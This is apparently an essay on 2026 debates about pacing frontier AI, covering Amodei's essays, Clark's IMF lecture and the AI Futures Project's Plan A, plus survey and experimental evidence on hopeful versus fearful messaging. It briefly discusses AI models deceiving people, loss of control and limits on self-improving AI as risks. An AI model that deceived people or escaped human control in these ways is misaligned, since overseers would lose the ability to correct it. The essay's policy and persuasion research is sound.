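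Amodei also answers the question Tabarrok asked in July. He agrees that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying them to learn about dangerous AI to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn an enormous amount from today's models, so even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Plan A uses similar reasoning to argue for continuing to a high level of capability before the long pause, but it calls for far more than two years.

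Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to the proposal to slow AI. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of agreement between the big laboratories but warned that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. The proposal Altman and Musk welcomed bases its case for slowing down on danger.

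The press shortened this message much as it had shortened Plan A. *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026) summarised the essay as a warning about AI's risks. A month later, an Associated Press story described the essay as a proposal for companies to coordinate a pause, although Amodei had said it was not.

Karpf welcomed the attack on commercial racing but objected to who was making it. He wrote that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. He doubted that the industry should police itself. He wants governments to restrain companies, whereas Krier is more afraid of governments.

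### Clark at the IMF

Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), came closer to Kokotajlo's argument than Amodei had. At the IMF's annual meetings in Bangkok on 16 October, she compared AI to a Formula 1 car that could leave the track. She said the industry might be giving humanity "the biggest gift", but the gift might not be worth much if the car ran people over. *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought she was understating the danger. He compared it to racing at night, perhaps without brakes, and said the toys he buys for his children are more tightly regulated than the AI he works on. He also urged companies to share ways of limiting the risks until common rules exist, according to EFE's *Anthropic aboga por compartir mecanismos de seguridad a falta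 de regulación común* (2026).

The next day, Clark gave a lecture to hundreds of officials and spoke mainly about AI's benefits. He published the text in his newsletter, *Import AI 477* (2026), where he explains that he wanted to show how humanity can share in these benefits with "proper foresight and restraint". He told the audience that the singularity has begun, meaning a period when AI speeds up science so much that people struggle to keep up. He said that for half a century countries have employed more and more researchers and got less out of each one. He thinks AI may reverse this, because it now contributes central ideas to mathematical proofs, finds candidates for new drugs and operates laboratory equipment. He also warned that the same abilities bring new dangers, since better coding has already led to better cyberattacks.

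Clark said that an internal Anthropic model projects American output could reach $44 trillion by 2030, up from a little over $30 trillion now, according to 财联社's *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026). That is growth of roughly 10% a year. Clark admitted that the projection sounds extravagant, though Plan A forecasts about as much growth in 2032 alone as the model projects over four years. He called for international cooperation on unusually strict rules and said that only a few years remain to build safeguards.

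His lecture came closer to the prosperity framing than anything else in the autumn debate. But the projection assumes that AI keeps improving, and he did not attribute it to a slowdown. Like Kokotajlo in July, he treated restraint as the condition for enjoying the wealth. He also had a commercial reason to talk about growth, because Anthropic was about to offer its shares to investors.

EconoTimes presented a speech about the benefits of AI as a warning, under the headline *Anthropic Warns AI Could Transform US Economy by 2030* (2026).

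### Six weeks and ten years

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He again begins with medicine, science and reducing poverty, and argues that the right choices can make AI's risks "very small". The law he proposes would include risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most capable models. By then Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators. Also by then, the White House had advocated similar steps for the whole industry and agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

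Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The headline of Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, mentions the delay and the proposed rules but again omits the benefits.

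Mowshowitz (2026), who shares Amodei's concern, complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei seems to feel obliged to open with AI's great potential. He also complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that things will turn out well if everyone does their job. Unlike Plan A, Amodei uses abundance as a reason not to slow down too far. He considers a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because people would lose so much.

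The AI Futures Project responded the next day. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction that does not go far enough. He doubts that one or two more years would be enough to learn how to align a superintelligence. He thinks this would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international deal.

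He also estimates how long Amodei's measures would delay AI progress. Under the proposed speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. The group's modelling suggests that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if it continued throughout the takeoff. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. All these estimates are very uncertain, but the delays are far shorter than Plan A's ten years.

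Lifland recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. Governments should then try very hard to negotiate something like Plan A or Plan S. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. This advice is closer to Tabarrok's description of the group's position than to the quick scaling that Larsen emphasised in July.

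Lifland quotes Amodei's objection to a pause, including the line about AI's great benefits. He replies that the main goal should be to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. He could have answered instead with Plan A's forecast, in which people become enormously rich before anyone builds superintelligence.

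## Whether hopeful messages persuade better than fearful ones

The Semafor journalist guessed that optimism might win more support for a slowdown than fear would, and Kokotajlo replied that his group was not trying to persuade anyone. Researchers and campaigners have tested hopeful and frightening messages about AI, and their results mostly count against the journalist's guess.

A message can get people's attention, convince them that AI is dangerous, or win their support for a slowdown. Succeeding at one doesn't guarantee succeeding at the others. Someone might share a frightening article with friends and still oppose a deal with China.

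### An experiment with hope and fear

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* reports the closest thing to a direct test, which Johanna ran for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. (X-risk is short for existential risk, such as the risk of human extinction.) Johanna randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different article explaining that future AI could cause a catastrophe, either because people misuse it or because they lose control of it. One article described only the dangers, one was more hopeful and described promising work on reducing them, and one moved from fear to hope. The fourth group was the control.

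The frightening article did the most to convince people of the danger. Of its readers, 9% gave the risk the highest rating, 7 out of 7, compared with 2% of the control group. The article also did the most to raise support for a six-month pause in some AI development. People who felt more afraid were more likely to support the pause, and people who felt more hopeful were less likely to.

The results differed when Johanna asked about a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support for it. Average support was highest with the hopeful article, but the differences could easily be due to chance. With about 300 people in each group, the experiment would probably not have detected a difference smaller than 0.2 standard deviations, so the hopeful article might be slightly more or slightly less persuasive than the others.

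The hopeful article seems to have persuaded readers partly because they thought regulation would work and partly because they found the article more credible. Readers who felt afraid still tended to support regulation more, so the article's description of solutions, rather than its cheerful tone, may have persuaded people.

People who read either the hopeful or the frightening article said they were more likely to look up information about AI risk and talk about it, but these effects were small, and nobody checked whether they followed through. Johanna also warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. None of the articles promised that a slowdown would make people rich, so the experiment tested hope about safety rather than hope about prosperity.

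### Good news about AI

The prosperity framing ties the benefits of AI to slowing it down. In most experiments, the hopeful message promises benefits without that link, so readers can reasonably conclude that no slowdown is needed.

In May 2024, American researchers gave about 1,700 people a mock news article of some 400 words, either about AI's benefits to health, work and education or about its risks. Compared with 1,330 people who read only a definition of AI, those who read about the benefits supported developing AI more, by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale, and those who read about the risks supported it less, by 0.67 points. The article about risks also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the article about benefits had no clear effect on it.

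Hopeful messages did worse in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025). A representative sample of 2,142 Americans received either good or bad news about AI's effect on the environment, and the good news lowered support for regulation. The environment is a narrower subject than prosperity, but Plan A faces a similar danger, because someone who has just read that AI will cure cancer may want it sooner.

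People may also not believe hopeful messages. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August in which conservative and liberal Americans reacted to scripts about AI. One script made the "techno-optimistic" case against the safety campaigners, and participants disbelieved many of its claims about health, food production and the economy. They also doubted that AI would solve its own energy problem or be an endlessly patient tutor for children. The summary gives no scores or number of participants, and focus groups cannot show how common a view is. People might also trust the same promises more if they came from someone who wanted to slow AI.

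Plan A's promises are even harder to believe, since it forecasts 200-fold growth in a decade, far more than most economists expect. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) argues that *AI 2027* felt unrealistic to many people because they have little intuition for exponential growth. That explanation is speculative, but if it is right, the boom in *AI 2040* would feel unrealistic for the same reason.

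### Dangers people can picture

Trippenbach and colleagues work mostly for organisations that want the public to demand AI regulation, and they think warnings about extinction are a poor way to achieve this. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact a politician. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall, though fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24.

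All six themes were harms, so this test cannot compare hope with fear. The test also relied on people's own judgments of which messages were compelling, and people are not always good at judging what would change their minds. The focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues cite show one problem with the winning theme. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

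Another experiment casts more doubt on whether warnings about job loss persuade people. According to ScienceBlog, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. They told some participants that experts expected AI to be capable of replacing workers in many professions by 2026, and told others 2030 or 2060. Participants moved their own forecasts a little earlier, but their support for policies such as retraining and a universal basic income hardly changed. Menon called these beliefs "stubborn" in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. So people may pick job loss as the most compelling subject but not change their views when they read a forecast of it.

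Warnings about catastrophe seem to work better when they cite something that has already happened. In its July groups, Engagious tried to make catastrophe plausible by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. This was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In August it replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face hack. Most participants had never heard of it, many were horrified, and they stopped treating the danger as far-fetched. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script between the rounds, for instance by admitting that the risks sound like science fiction, so the hack may not fully explain the different response.

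*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports much larger experiments, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI catastrophe, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. On a ten-point scale, the effect was too weak to be sure of.

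People often cite Hoes and Gilardi's work in arguments about fear, but they were testing whether talk of extinction makes people forget AI's present harms. They found no consistent evidence that it does. In their second experiment, they also asked about support for AI policies, but their article does not compare how hope and fear affected that support. Their results do show that a few alarming headlines can make people somewhat more worried about catastrophe.

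### What the public already thinks

Most Americans already think AI is moving too quickly and don't need a new pitch to persuade them. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults in which 64% said this and only 8% said it was moving too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% said it was moving too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans. *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (Tech Newsday, 2026) reports that another pollster found 71% in May.

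Support is about as high when the question is about action. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. A September 2026 CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. That resembles Plan A, but it is easy to support a slowdown in general, and none of these polls included a question about allowing Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

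Far fewer people expect abundance. In an Economist/YouGov poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 17% thought AI's effect on the American economy would be positive, 45% negative, and 24% equally positive and negative. In a model by Korinek and colleagues, AI with the abilities the public expects would make the economy only about 8% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI, far short of 200-fold growth.

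The prosperity framing may still be able to persuade many people because so few have heard that AI could make them rich, or people may have heard this and not believe it. The reaction to the techno-optimistic script favours the second possibility, as does the lack of trust in the companies making the promises. Gallup (2026) found that only 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among people under 30, that share fell from 30% to 20%.

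Some kinds of good news might persuade people more easily. CBS News found that Americans are optimistic about the scientific advances AI could bring, even though they worry about jobs. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that most adults in the September poll want the government to make economic growth a high priority in its approach to AI. But about 80% say the same about keeping AI under human control, and about half say it about promoting innovation. A campaigner could therefore mention growth without annoying most people, but would probably do better to start with control.

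Most of the public already leans toward a slowdown, so campaigners may gain more by making people care about the issue than by persuading more of them to agree. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries in which AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero for years and rose only in August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots. This suggests that bad news gets attention, though the coverage was about particular children, not human extinction.

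Alexander's argument from surplus is meant for a different audience, the accelerationists who oppose a slowdown. They are a small part of any national sample, so an average for the whole public is weak evidence of whether a promise of wealth would persuade them.

### Fear with something to do

Psychologists have studied frightening messages for decades, mostly in health campaigns. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction, which put the average person who saw one ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear backfired.

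Fearful messages worked better when they also told people that they could do something about the danger or that doing so would help. The effect was 0.43 standard deviations with such a statement and 0.21 without one. The comparison is across different studies, so the messages may also have differed in other ways. Still, the result fits Johanna's finding that people's support for regulation depended on whether they thought it would work.

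In a climate experiment published in 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The most effective intervention depended on the outcome measured. Making people feel negative emotions about climate change increased information sharing the most, by 12.1%. Belief in climate change rose most, by 2.3%, when the researchers made the problem feel closer to people's own lives. Support for climate policies rose most, by 2.6%, when people wrote a letter to a member of a future generation. None of the interventions got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and several made them do less.

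So one message spread best, and a different one won the most support for policies. If AI is similar, *AI 2027* could have been better for getting noticed, and *AI 2040* could still be better for winning support for a deal. But climate change was already familiar to almost everyone, and none of the eleven interventions simply described a rich and happy future.

Compared with *AI 2027*, Plan A adds a hopeful picture and a course of action. If readers found it more persuasive, the reason might be the promise of wealth or relief that somebody had a plan. More evidence supports the second explanation. Engagious found that people supported six specific policies, including safety tests, incident reports and a kill switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives also liked specific measures better than "more regulation". Some conservative men feared that China would not restrain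 itself if America did, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.

Plan A offers weaker reassurance than a health campaign, though, because a smoker can decide to quit, while Plan A calls for a treaty with China that only governments can sign. Its authors also think the plan is unlikely to happen, and Kokotajlo thinks it could end in catastrophe even if governments carry it out. These admissions are honest, but they may leave readers less confident that the plan would help.

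### A test that would settle it

Nobody appears to have published an experiment using Plan A's own wording. A good experiment would separately test passages on the danger of a race to superintelligence, the plan for a verified deal, and the prosperity that Plan A predicts under that deal. For each passage, participants would read either the real version or a neutral text of the same length. This would create eight groups, ranging from people who read only neutral text to people who read the whole argument.

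| Group | Compared with | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Prosperity and plan | Danger and plan | Is hope a better pitch than fear? |
| Danger, plan and prosperity | Danger and plan | Does the promise of wealth add anything? |
| Danger and plan | Danger only | Does a course of action persuade by itself? |
| Prosperity only | Neutral text only | Does good news about AI lower support for slowing it? |

The researchers could measure attention by offering everyone a link to the full scenario and recording who opens it and how long they read. They could measure belief by asking how likely a catastrophe is. The question about support should describe the real proposal, with a ten-year delay, foreign inspectors and limits on robots, because people might like a slowdown in general and reject this one. The researchers could also let people send a message to their member of Congress, which takes more effort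 than ticking a box.

About 12,500 participants, or nearly 1,600 in each group, would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between any two groups. That is about 0.17 points on a seven-point scale if answers vary by a typical amount. This difference is small, but we should expect a small one. When pollsters asked Americans about a six-month pause in April 2023, support was 58% with no arguments, 61% with an argument in favour, and 60% with arguments on both sides.

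The researchers should also vary the promise. Some people could read that the economy will grow 200-fold, and others could read only about cures for diseases or a yearly payment of $45,000. If the smaller promises worked better, the forecast of 200-fold growth would be hurting Plan A's case. Everyone should then read a critic's reply and answer the questions again a month later, because in real politics opponents respond and people forget.

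Finally, the experiment needs a separate sample of congressional staff and technology workers. This sample would have to be much smaller, so it could detect only large effects. But these are the people Alexander hopes to win over, and they might react to a promise of 80% growth quite differently from a public that already mostly wants AI to slow down.
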